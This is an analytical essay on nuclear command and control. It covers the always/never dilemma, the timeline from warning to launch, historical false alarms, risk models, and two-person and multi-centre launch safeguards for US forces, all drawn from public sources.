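# Whether speed and constraint can coexist in high-readiness military command systems

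## The demand that nuclear weapons always work on order and never without it

High-readiness command systems are military organisations that keep weapons, crews and communications ready to act within minutes of an order. Nuclear forces are the best-known case, and the one where a mistake would do the most harm. A government that relies on nuclear weapons to deter attack has to convince an enemy that it would retaliate, even after terrible damage. It also has to be sure that no weapon goes off through an accident, a misunderstanding or an officer's own decision. Whether one force can meet both demands is a central question in the study of nuclear command and control. *The Fulcrum of Fragility* (Arceneaux and Feaver, 2023) defines nuclear command and control as the operational means by which a state manages, deploys and potentially releases its nuclear weapons.

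Nuclear weapons should always launch when the proper authority orders it, and never otherwise. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, called this the always/never dilemma and set it out at length in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over US nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, insiders in the US programme speak of the "always/never rule". Formally, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason.

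Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, took up Feaver's phrase in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a book about accidents and US nuclear weapons. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, by Milan, transcribes a passage in which Sagan describes what political leaders demanded of commanders during the Cold War. Commanders had to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, whether the United States had struck first or had just suffered a catastrophic nuclear attack. They also had to prevent every serious weapon accident, accidental detonation and unauthorised use. Sagan concluded that the politicians had asked the military "to do the impossible". He wrote that the commands did worse than the public knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected, and he blamed their failures on the inherent limits of organisations,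 not on incompetence. "Impossible" is therefore best read as meaning that no organisation can promise zero failures over decades, though some arrangements come much closer than others.

Even the official standard for "never" allows a small risk. The Department of Defense requires that, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. For a weapon in a credible accident, such as a fire or an aircraft crash, the limit is one in a million. These limits concern accidents, which are only part of what "never" covers. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, follows Feaver in separating accidental use, which comes from sloppy handling or faulty design, from unauthorised use, where military personnel fire without permission.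 An officer might do that to subvert the chain of command, or because enemy troops are about to overrun the position. Good engineering deals with accidents but does much less to stop such an officer, who may know exactly how the weapon works.

The requirement that nuclear weapons always work on order conflicts with the requirement that they never work without it. If a missile crew needs a code from outside to fire, neither the crew nor an intruder who overpowers it can start a war alone. But if an attack destroys the capital or cuts the links to it before the code goes out, the crew cannot fire a working missile. Storing the code with the crew would solve this problem, but it would also let the crew or an intruder fire without an order.

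Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that heavy oversight guards against unwanted use but slows a state's response and leaves its arsenal more exposed to pre-emption (an attack on the weapons) and decapitation (an attack on the leaders and command centres). Fewer layers of authorisation have the opposite effects. He concludes that this dilemma forces every nuclear state to make trade-offs. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers (2017) identify a further demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more closely than ordinary ones, and note that some measures for strict civilian control made the dilemma worse.

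### Kinds of measure and places of authority

Positive control usually means measures, such as a spare command post, that make sure crews carry out an authorised order. Negative control means measures, such as a coded lock, that prevent use without one. Narang (2020) treats the balance between them as a state's answer to Feaver's problem. Some measures serve both purposes. For example, a message format that lets a crew recognise a genuine order also lets it reject a false one.

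Arceneaux warned in his 2015 paper that writers have used the terms "positive control" and "negative control" with several meanings. The Department of Defense, for example, uses "positive control" to mean guarding weapons against theft, loss and unauthorised access, which is close to what most scholars would call negative control. It calls measures that allow authorised use and block unauthorised use "use control".

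Feaver also distinguishes between assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, political leaders keep central control over both the physical weapons and decisions about their use. Under delegative control, lower-level commanders hold the weapons and are free to decide whether to use them. Assertive control favours "never" but slows the response, while delegative control favours "always" but leaves fewer barriers to a mistaken or rogue launch. These are the ends of a spectrum, and real systems fall in between.

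States also move along this spectrum. Someone at the bottom of the chain of command has to fire the weapon, so every state must eventually give subordinates the ability to use it. Arceneaux and Feaver therefore ask when a state does so. In their revised scheme, a delegative state hands over the ability to fire in peacetime, and an assertive state withholds it until late in a crisis. A state with what they call conditional control keeps tight custody of its weapons in peacetime, then rapidly assembles them and releases them to commanders as a crisis begins. Arceneaux classes Russia as conditional and China as assertive.

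Arceneaux and Feaver write that officers under delegative control have the ability to use nuclear weapons at any time "even if not the authority". A state can try to hand down ability and authority separately, and coded locks exist for this purpose. They let a government give soldiers assembled weapons while withholding the ability to use them, and Arceneaux observes that leaders can then keep central control deeper into a crisis.

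### From sensor to weapon

The nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) has to satisfy both demands. It consists of the sensors, links, command posts, procedures and people that connect leaders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe it as a patchwork that grew over decades and that nobody designed as a whole. Its functions still follow a definite order, which Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, gives as detecting and characterising an attack, convening the president and senior advisers, sending the decision to the forces in a form they can authenticate, and keeping control of whatever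 survives.

Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, an assessment has the highest credibility when it draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared.

The reports go to command posts. The main one is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and another is at the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning organisation, judges whether North America is under attack. Aircraft stand by in case an enemy destroys the fixed sites. Cortino and Murphy say that at least one of the four E-4B command aircraft is always in the air, whereas the Department of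 Defense says one is always ready to take off within minutes.

The assessment goes to the leader. In the United States this is the president, who may consult advisers but needs nobody's consent. If the president decides to strike, the command posts send a launch order, a short coded message called an Emergency Action Message in the US. Crews check that the order is genuine and carry it out. Missile, submarine and bomber crews cannot use their weapons on their own initiative because they all need a code from outside.

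The weapons travel by three routes, which strategists call the nuclear triad:

- Land-based intercontinental missiles, at present the Minuteman III, stand in underground silos with crews on duty at separate launch centres.
- Submarines of the Ohio class carry Trident II missiles at sea, where an enemy has great difficulty finding them.
- Bombers, the B-52 and the B-2, carry cruise missiles and gravity bombs, and a commander can send them into the air before anyone has decided to attack.

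The American nuclear command chain uses agreement between separate sensors at the top and between crew members at the bottom, but one person makes the decision in the middle.

### Why speed and constraint might coexist, and why they might not

Speed and constraint may conflict less than the always/never literature suggests. That literature mostly treats them as a trade-off, but most of what makes a force fast happens before any order arrives. Staffs choose targets, match weapons to them and write plans. Technicians maintain the missiles, and trained crews sit at their posts with the communication links already open. None of this kills anyone, and nearly all of it can be stopped or reversed. The irreversible harm comes when a crew launches or releases a weapon. A state can therefore prepare as fast as it likes and require joint approval only for the launch or release. If the people who must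 agree are already in place, asking for their approval should take seconds.

Such a rule forbids any one person, crew or machine from carrying out the final step without anyone else's agreement. A hypothetical example shows its appeal. Suppose an officer carries out a genuine order 99 times in 100 and, without an order, would fire once in 1,000 opportunities. Now require two such officers to act together, and assume that their failings are independent. The pair carries out a genuine order 0.99 × 0.99 of the time, or about 98 per cent, and fires without an order 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or once in a million. Adding the second officer doesn't remove the dilemma, but it looks like an extremely good trade, because it lowers the chance of carrying out a genuine order by about one percentage point and makes unordered use a thousand times rarer.

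Preparation can be dangerous, because an enemy who sees weapons leave storage may reasonably take it for the start of an attack. Arceneaux counts this among the dangers of conditional control. But the two main objections concern the last step.

A step that needs agreement may fail when it matters. The 99 per cent figure in the calculation is doubtful. It might hold in an exercise, but a real order would arrive in conditions no crew has ever experienced, perhaps garbled, over damaged links, or to people who have just learned that their families are dead. The failures would not be independent either, since the same blast or the same doubt could stop both officers. Requiring an officer's consent protects against a wrongful launch only if the officer might really refuse, and an officer who might refuse could also refuse a proper order. Drill and authentication reduce this problem by teaching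 crews to refuse everything except a valid message, but they also make the crew's agreement a judgement about the message rather than the war.

The other objection is that an enemy may attack the people whose agreement is needed. Accidents happen at random, but an enemy can deliberately target these few people. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, explains that the United States built the ability to respond while under attack, before it loses most of its nuclear forces, their command system and even the president. Feaver and Geers doubt that any state could afford communications hardened against every worst case. A government could accept agreement from any two of a larger group of officers, but each added officer creates more pairs who could conspire or make the same mistake. Alternatively, it could give subordinates permission in advance,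 known as predelegation, which weakens the safeguard to preserve the deterrent.

The strength of the case against requiring agreement before a launch depends on how much of the command system would survive an attack and whether a reply has to be immediate. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019), a former Pentagon official, recalls that the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s expected the system to deliver devastating retaliation after a Soviet first strike, though perhaps less coherently if the attack came as a surprise. He thinks a response to surprise nuclear use could reasonably wait many hours. If he is right, there is much less need to hurry, and the case against requiring agreement is much weaker. He also notes the opposing worry that nobody could rule out an attack paralysing the system. Cortino and Murphy report that experts still frequently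 question how well the communications would survive. Decapitation is therefore a serious danger, but nobody outside the classified world can state its size with confidence, so it is risky to rely on a safeguard that works only if the danger is small.

Little more can be said about safeguards in general, because they differ so much in where they act and what they require people to do. Four questions help in judging any one of them.

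1. What does it block? A lock may stop a thief or a rogue crew and do nothing about a genuine order that rests on a false alarm.
2. How much time does it cost? A second officer already at the console costs far less than a second official whom somebody has to find and brief.
3. When is it relaxed? Arceneaux expects Russia to remove its coded locks while mobilising, which would take them away just as the pressure to fire begins to rise.
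4. Whom does it leave unconstrained? The officers who guard and launch American weapons work under rules that require a second person or an outside code, and those rules do not bind the president, who can give the order alone.

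## Where the minutes go between warning and launch

The delay a second approval adds depends on what else is happening while somebody seeks it. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the American coast takes about 15. If a president wants to fire the silo-based Minuteman missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, which strategists call launch under attack, every step from detection to launch has to fit into that time. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives.

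The most detailed public schedule is in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), which reconstructs the American response to a Russian attack minute by minute. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton and co-founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons. The times are one expert's estimates for one scenario.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step | What mainly sets its length |
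|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the engines | Physics |
| 1 to 4 | Warning teams make a first assessment | Procedure |
| 4 to 9 | Staff reach the president and convene advisers | Procedure |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | Procedure |
| 10 to 17 | The president decides, while radars confirm the attack | Choice, up to a deadline |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president names an option and proves his or her identity | Procedure |
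| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon war room sends the launch order | Procedure |
| 20 to 22 | Missile crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals | Procedure |
| 22 to 27 | The missiles leave their silos | A pre-set firing sequence |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land | Physics |

### From the first sign to the last missile

Satellites can detect a missile's exhaust only while its engines burn, a period of four to seven minutes. The warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must then report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. They have three minutes from the first sensor reports to do this, according to Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018). If confidence is medium or high, staff call the president and try to connect the senior advisers to the call.

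The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the available responses and the casualties each would cause, then recommends a response. Blair estimated in 2019 that this briefing takes about a minute, but wrote in 2018 that it may last only 30 seconds in some high-threat situations. The president may then have six minutes or less to decide.

The briefing can be this short only because the targeting and planning are finished beforehand. Lawyers also review the options, which then go into a book that a military aide carries near the president, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists. Strategic Command keeps revising the options as targets change. Blair estimates that a ready-made option takes only minutes to execute, while a new one could take hours or days.

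Once the president has chosen, the war room issues a challenge, and the president answers with a code from a card known as the biscuit. This takes seconds and confirms only the president's identity. The war room then needs a couple of minutes to format and send the launch order, which is shorter than a tweet. The order specifies the war plan and the firing time and includes two sets of codes, one to unlock the weapons and one for the crews to compare with codes in their safes. Minuteman crews then have a little over a minute to complete their checklist according to Blair's 2018 account, or two minutes according to the 2019 schedule.

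### How far to trust the figures

The launch crews' part of the timeline is the best documented. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) reports that in the late Cold War about 90 per cent of the Minuteman force could supposedly launch within three minutes of an authenticated order. Lewis, an arms control specialist, estimates that the launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. Knight-Boyle gives one minute for the war room to send the order and two minutes for launch after the crews receive it. These numbers differ by a minute or two, and crews can time themselves as they rehearse the steps.

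The president's share is much less certain. In 2017 The Japan Times reported Blair's view that a president would have at most ten minutes. Blair wrote "six minutes or less" in 2018, without giving a source, and his 2019 schedule leaves seven. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had six minutes to decide. Knight-Boyle, citing the Congressional Research Service, says that experts estimate less than ten. These accounts suggest a window of roughly six to ten minutes, but they are not independent, since Knight-Boyle takes several other timings from Blair's schedule.

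Small changes in the other steps can also have large effects on the president's decision time, because the president gets only the minutes those steps leave. Blair wrote in 2018 that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president's order. In his 2019 schedule, the last missile leaves about ten minutes after the decision. If the faster figure is right, the president could wait until minute 22 instead of minute 17, and would have about twelve minutes to decide.

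Much larger figures usually cover more than the president's decision. Lewis subtracts the launch process from a 30-minute missile flight and gets a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes, but that time also has to cover the assessment and the conference.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required of the Pentagon, is the fullest official treatment. Chambers and colleagues interviewed 33 specialists, including retired heads of Strategic Command. For the most urgent case they give only "a limited number of minutes", which is compatible with Blair's figures but doesn't confirm them. They object more to the idea of a single sequence from warning to launch. They say leaders can move back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses, and a president can always decide to wait.

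### Physics, procedure and choice

No reform can slow an incoming missile. American radars have a range of 3,000 miles, according to Knight-Boyle, so they detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch. Bombers need eight hours or more to reach their targets, whatever anyone decides in the first half hour.

Procedure takes up most of the remaining time. Assessment, conference, briefing, authentication, transmission and crew checks take roughly 15 of the first 22 minutes in Blair's schedule. Better equipment or training could shorten some of these steps. However, the three minutes of assessment and the two minutes of crew checks exist to catch mistakes, so shortening them would save time but reduce safety.

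The deadline comes from the choice to keep open the option of firing the silo missiles before they are hit. In Blair's schedule, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already landed. Chambers and colleagues note that submarines at sea and, with enough warning, bombers can escape an attack. The time pressure therefore falls on the silo missiles, which cannot move, and on the command system.

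A government can revise its choice of alert level. Ford recounts that the United States took its bombers off 15-minute alert in 1991 and unloaded their nuclear weapons. The Minuteman force stayed on what the National Security Archive (2019) calls hair-trigger alert.

Ford insists that having the option to launch on warning differs from having a policy of doing so, and Chambers and colleagues say that several administrations have declined to rely on that option. Blair thought practice mattered more than policy. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who described the system as "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair called this pressure "jamming" the president. The official study offers him some support. It reports that the military has rewritten its conference scripts to be more conversational and less interrogative,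 which suggests that the earlier procedure did not leave presidents feeling free to wait.

If a missile arrives in 15 minutes, the schedule leaves the president no time to think. Blair's steps before the decision take ten minutes, and those after it take five to ten. Staff could shorten the briefing and the conference by only a few minutes. Launching the silo missiles in time is therefore doubtful in an attack from close-in submarines, even if only the president has to agree.

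### Where a second approval would fit

A second approval adds little delay if it runs alongside a step that has to happen anyway. Suppose a president needs five minutes to decide and a second official needs six. If the official starts only when the president has finished, the decision takes eleven minutes. If both hear the same briefing and deliberate at the same time, it takes six, so the second approval adds one minute.

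Parts of the American system already work in parallel. Staff in the war room listen to the conference and begin preparing a launch order before the president has announced a choice. NORAD and Strategic Command assess the same sensor data at the same time, and the two officers of a missile crew check the same message together.

Reaching the second official in time is the harder problem. Blair wrote that in exercises and real incidents over the preceding decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers before the decision. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. A rule requiring agreement from one particular cabinet member would therefore fail fairly often in a surprise attack. The rule would work better if the second post always had someone on duty who, like the president, had an aide and a secure line. Staff could then connect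 both officials during the five minutes Blair's schedule already allows for calling the president.

The warning system has its own form of joint approval, and this one does take minutes. In normal times an attack counts as confirmed only when two kinds of sensor agree, usually satellites and radar. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used earlier estimates to calculate how long leaders would have under different rules. For Russian leaders facing an attack by land-based missiles, the most likely values were 16 minutes if one kind of sensor was enough and 11 if both had to agree, so waiting for the second sensor takes about five minutes.

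The requirement for two indications of an attack is a weaker safeguard in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites and radar, and treated any two of the three as enough for high confidence. If relations are tense, intelligence supplies one of the two indications before any sensor detects anything. A single faulty satellite could supply the other. NORAD's planners also regarded the unexplained loss of a sensor during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

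Chambers and colleagues count the international situation among the protections against false alarms, because analysts consider whether an attack would make sense at the time. This reasoning protects the country in calm periods, when a surprise attack would make little sense, but in a crisis it makes a false alarm more believable.

### Five alarms and what stopped them

In 1979 the American warning system displayed a full-scale Soviet attack because someone had loaded a test scenario into it. The following year a faulty computer chip produced a similar display. In both cases duty officers checked the displays against satellite and radar data, found no missiles and ended the alarm within minutes.

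One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, told Blair that a call woke him with a report of 220 Soviet missiles launched from submarines. A second call raised the number to 2,200. As he prepared to phone Carter, he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. Blair dates the episode to 1979 and blames the computer chip, but Chambers and colleagues place the chip failure in 1980, so Blair has either the year or the cause wrong.

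In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a handful of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false within minutes and reported it as a malfunction. He neither had nor needed a second officer's consent. Barrett and colleagues rate this alarm as roughly equal to the American warning level at which two sensors seem to agree, one step below a conference with the leader. A system can require several people to agree to a launch and still allow any one of them to stop it.

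In 1995, Russian radars correctly detected a rocket rising from Norway. It was carrying scientific instruments, but operators took it for a possible Trident missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who opened the briefcase used for nuclear orders. The Russian leadership decided not to retaliate, and within minutes it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which a warning led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear reply. In the known American cases, people correctly identified false warnings before they became a presidential decision about nuclear use. Chambers and colleagues write that this is true of all past false warnings, but in 1995 the decision did reach Yeltsin.

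In 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency, which is outside the military warning system, sent an alert to phones, television and radio saying that a ballistic missile was on its way. Federal investigators later found that the employee had mistaken a drill for a real attack, although the first press reports blamed a wrong button. Knight-Boyle reports that the agency took 18 minutes to correct the alert by email and 38 by text message. The military confirmed that it had detected no missile, so the president's decision window never opened, but 18 minutes is longer than any estimate of that window. The delay shows that getting a correction to everyone who has acted on an error is a separate task from finding the error, and may take longer.

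When one kind of sensor reports a possible attack, NORAD calls a Missile Display Conference. If a second kind seems to confirm it, a Threat Assessment Conference follows, and only a high-confidence warning leads to a Missile Attack Conference with the president. The yearly figures that Barrett and colleagues use for 1977 to 1983 total 999 Missile Display Conferences and six Threat Assessment Conferences. No American alarm is known to have led to a Missile Attack Conference. The checks plainly removed almost all the false signals, but the record does not show what a president would have done with one that got through.

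### When an alarm outlasts the deadline

A simple model connects the alarms with the schedule. An alarm becomes dangerous if nobody has resolved it by the time the leader must decide. The expected number of such alarms in a year is the number of serious alarms multiplied by the chance that one lasts longer than the decision window:

yearly risk of an unresolved alarm = alarm rate × P(resolution time > decision window)

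Suppose, for illustration, that serious alarms occur at random, on average once a year, and that the time needed to resolve one follows an exponential distribution with an average of three minutes. The chance that an alarm is still open after w minutes is then e^(−w/3), which is 13.5 per cent for a six-minute window and 26.4 per cent for a four-minute window. The expected number of alarms still open at the end of the window is therefore 0.135 or 0.264 a year. The chance of at least one in a year is slightly lower, at 12.7 or 23.2 per cent.

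Losing two minutes of a six-minute window therefore nearly doubles the risk of reaching the deadline with the alarm still unresolved. This is the strongest argument against adding a second approval that has to wait for the first. If that approval takes two minutes, the second person has to prevent about half of the resulting mistaken launches just to keep their number from rising. A second approval that runs in parallel does not add this risk.

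The same calculation applies to attempts to gain time by starting earlier. Blair reports that Strategic Command tries to get a head start, sometimes convening the conference before anyone has confirmed an attack or even before a missile has left the ground. This lengthens the window, but it also brings the president ambiguous events that used to stop at lower levels of command, which Blair says has happened several times. In the invented case, having two alarms a year instead of one would cancel out the benefit of about two extra minutes.

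The exponential distribution is the weakest part of the model. It implies that an alarm that has already lasted ten minutes is as likely to end in the next minute as one that has just begun. But simple faults probably clear up quickly and leave the puzzling ones behind. Suppose instead that nine alarms in ten take two minutes on average to resolve and the tenth takes twelve, so the overall average is still three minutes. The share unresolved after six minutes falls to 10.5 per cent, but the share unresolved after 15 minutes rises from 0.7 per cent to 2.9 per cent. A few more minutes then help with ordinary faults but do much less for the rare alarm that is hard to explain, for which the only real protection is the freedom to let the deadline pass.

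The model also does not cover what the leader decides if an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline. Such an alarm leads to war only if the leader chooses to launch, and the only known case of a leader facing that choice is Yeltsin's in 1995.

### Published estimates of the risk

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott published a model of this kind in 1986. According to Barrett and colleagues, they estimated the chance that a serious false alarm would remain unresolved during a crisis, when a leader might be under great pressure to launch. They did not estimate how often crises occur or include false alarms outside them, so their result is not a yearly risk of war.

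Much depends on the decision window they assumed. For an attack on Russia from nearby submarines, their best guess was zero minutes. In the simple model, a window of zero leaves every alarm unresolved at the deadline, however fast the operators work.

Barrett and colleagues reused the earlier team's decision times and added what that team's work had lacked. They treated false alarms as random events with a constant average rate and built a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could end in war. They then ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges. They put the most likely frequency of US-Russian crises at one in 50 years, which amounts to counting only the Cuban missile crisis, and assumed that each crisis would last 13 to 30 days.

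The analysis assumes that in calm periods two kinds of sensor must agree before anyone treats an attack as real, but that during a crisis a single unresolved sensor report can be enough. At the average rate of 1977 to 1983, each country would have about twelve first-level alarms in a 30-day crisis. Under this assumption, routine events could therefore cause a war.

The estimated yearly probability of mistaken launch by either country averaged 2 per cent, with a median of 0.9 per cent and a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. Under the assumption that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. About half of the average risk therefore came from calm periods, which most people would consider safe.

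The inputs cannot support precise conclusions. The alarm rates were about 30 years old when the article appeared, because NORAD had stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. The article also assumes that the Russian system works much like the American one. Its estimate of the chance that a leader would launch is even less reliable. Since no leader ever has, the article uses a statistical rule for events that have never happened. The rule starts by treating every probability as equally likely, then adjusts for the number of cases seen. With one case and no launch, it gives an average of one in three. That number comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, so it provides very little information about Yeltsin or anyone else.

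The historical record can't establish how likely an inadvertent war is either. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only estimates above about 8 per cent a year. If the true risk had been 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through those years without such a war would still have been about 47 per cent, so the record can't reliably distinguish that risk from one a hundred times smaller.

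Their median is close to an estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman, who put the chance of deterrence failing from all causes at around 1 per cent a year. This is weak confirmation, since they took their crisis frequency from him and his figure also covers other routes to war. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman sees significant challenges in adapting the method from nuclear power and spaceflight. A RAND report found that the United States does not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

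Comparisons within the model are more trustworthy than its totals, because many of the doubtful inputs affect both sides of a comparison. Decision time was one of the inputs that affected the results most. Barrett and colleagues tested what would happen if missile submarines stayed so far from the other country's coast that their missiles took as long to arrive as land-based ones. The median yearly risk fell from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent if one country did this credibly, and to 0.3 per cent if both did. They kept the sensors, alarm rates and launch procedures the same in every case and changed only how long people had to discover a mistake.

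## Two people, two keys and several launch centres

People in at least two places must agree to a launch in the about two minutes that missile crews have on Blair's schedule. This requirement builds on the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and two people must act together to use them.

The two-person rule dates from the late 1950s and was meant to stop a deranged officer or an intruder from setting off a weapon alone, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*. Fred Iklé, who studied the danger at RAND, later recalled that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon with no lock on it. He says in the same passage, quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, that he recommended both coded locks and two people at all critical controls. Wellerstein (2018), in *Ikle (RAND),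 “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, dates the study to October 1958 but mentions only its proposals for locks and sensors. The evidence for Iklé's part in the two-person rule is therefore mainly his own recollection.

The danger grew as the armed forces put more weapons on high alert. Sandia Corporation (1961), which ran an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the safety of these "maximum readiness" systems and put most emphasis on the risk of deliberate unauthorised detonation. According to the National Security Archive, the laboratories also worried about faulty equipment, damage from the environment and accidental human actions.

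### What counts as a violation

Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), a violation occurs when someone alone in a restricted area has the chance to tamper with a weapon or a critical component, even if that person touches nothing. Colleagues must report it. Losing sight of a colleague is not a violation if he or she couldn't have done any harm. For example, someone may use a lavatory unobserved if it gives no access to the weapon system.

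Each member of a team must also have passed the reliability screening, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and a guard at the entrance cannot serve as the second person for someone inside. Without these rules, a saboteur could work in front of a colleague who did not understand what was happening.

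An emergency can justify breaking the rule if it threatens people or the security of a weapon, but a war exercise does not count as an emergency. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) add that no emergency permits anyone to use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

### Inside the launch centre

Two officers run each Minuteman launch centre from an underground capsule. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls that his squadron in Montana had 50 missiles and five capsules, so four other capsules backed up his own.

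One of the two officers may sleep during part of a shift. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* traces this to the mid-1970s, when Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, cut Minuteman crew numbers by a third. It shortened shifts from 36 to 24 hours, let one officer sleep in the capsule and modified the equipment so that the other could not launch alone. Under the current rules, both must be awake if the container of authentication codes is open, a visitor is present, a seal looks doubtful or the blast door is unsecured. In 2013 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had twice that year caught crews breaking these rules by having the blast door open while one officer slept. For much of a shift, therefore, locked containers, numbered seals and the other launch centres protect against a lone officer.

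When a launch order arrives, both officers must authenticate it before either begins to unlock or fire the missiles. They then turn their keys together. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes an older centre where the two switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, notes that the older Titan II missile also had switches too far apart for one person to reach. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force public affairs article, says that today's crews must turn a key and three other switches at the same moment, which takes four hands and therefore both officers.

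Launching a missile from an American submarine involves more people. *Big Red*, Douglas Waller's (2001) account of life aboard the USS Nebraska, describes officers decoding and authenticating the message together before the captain and the executive officer accept it as genuine. The captain then uses a key to permit firing, and the weapons officer pulls a trigger in another compartment. Other sailors have to bring the submarine to launch depth and prepare the missiles, so the captain could hardly keep a launch secret from the crew.

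A submerged submarine cannot easily ask another vessel for a second vote, because it stays hidden by avoiding communication. The people who must agree to a launch all live together for months under one captain, so their judgements are less independent than those of separate missile crews. The barrier against a whole submarine crew launching without authorisation is a code that has to come from outside the vessel.

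### Two votes, a veto and a timer

A missile crew's key turn sends a launch vote to the missiles. A prompt launch needs votes from two separate crews, according to Wiese. The National Park Service adds that the second can come from another launch centre or from an airborne command post. A crew can also send a command that inhibits a launch, and the safety rules require crews to do so immediately if they see signs of an unauthorised one. Public sources support this outline of what follows:

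- If two centres vote to launch, the missiles launch. One other centre cannot stop them by objecting.
- If one centre votes to launch and another inhibits the command, the missiles stay in their silos.
- If one centre votes to launch and nobody objects, a timer runs for at least 30 minutes. The missiles then apparently launch.
- If no centre can send commands, an aircraft can launch the missiles by radio.

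The third case contradicts an officer, quoted by Wiese, who said that one crew cannot launch by itself. The U.S. Air Force explains that the delay gives other centres time to recognise a single launch command and inhibit it. The delay would be pointless if a single command had no effect. The officer's statement is therefore true as long as another centre is still working and monitoring for launch commands.

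This combination addresses both failures that the always/never requirement forbids. Any one of the four other centres can veto a rogue crew's command. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of missing the command, all four would miss it about six times in a million. A crew that refuses a genuine order cannot block a launch, because two willing crews outvote it. If an attack destroys every centre but one, the surviving crew can still retaliate after the timer runs out.

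Incoming missiles would land before the timer ran out, so the lone vote is useless for launching under attack and makes sense only for retaliating afterwards. The designers made this exception to joint approval slow so that it would work after a devastating attack but be easy to stop at any other time.

A similar principle applies to the aircraft. Normally, missile crews must keep a hold-off timer from reaching zero and prevent the aircraft from sending commands to the silos. If every centre fell silent, nobody would reset the timer, and the missiles would presumably begin to accept the aircraft's commands.

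A system that treats a launch centre's silence as permission needs a way to tell whether the crew is dead or the equipment has failed. In October 2010, The Atlantic reported that a launch centre fault at a base in Wyoming had cut normal communications with 50 missiles for up to an hour. In peacetime, if crews can't monitor a missile, the safety rules generally require someone to go to the silo and lock the missile's safety switch by hand, and a two-person team to guard the site. If only one centre can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, its crew has to erase the launch codes and keep only the code that inhibits a launch.

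These restrictions loosen at high readiness. The crew of a lone centre may then keep its launch codes, and the Air Force is supposed to bring in a second crew as soon as possible. Once it arrives, four officers serve in the capsule, at least two of them awake, and both crews must authenticate an order before either acts. Agreement between two crews in the same room thus replaces agreement between centres. This protects against a rogue pair but not against an intruder who captures the capsule.

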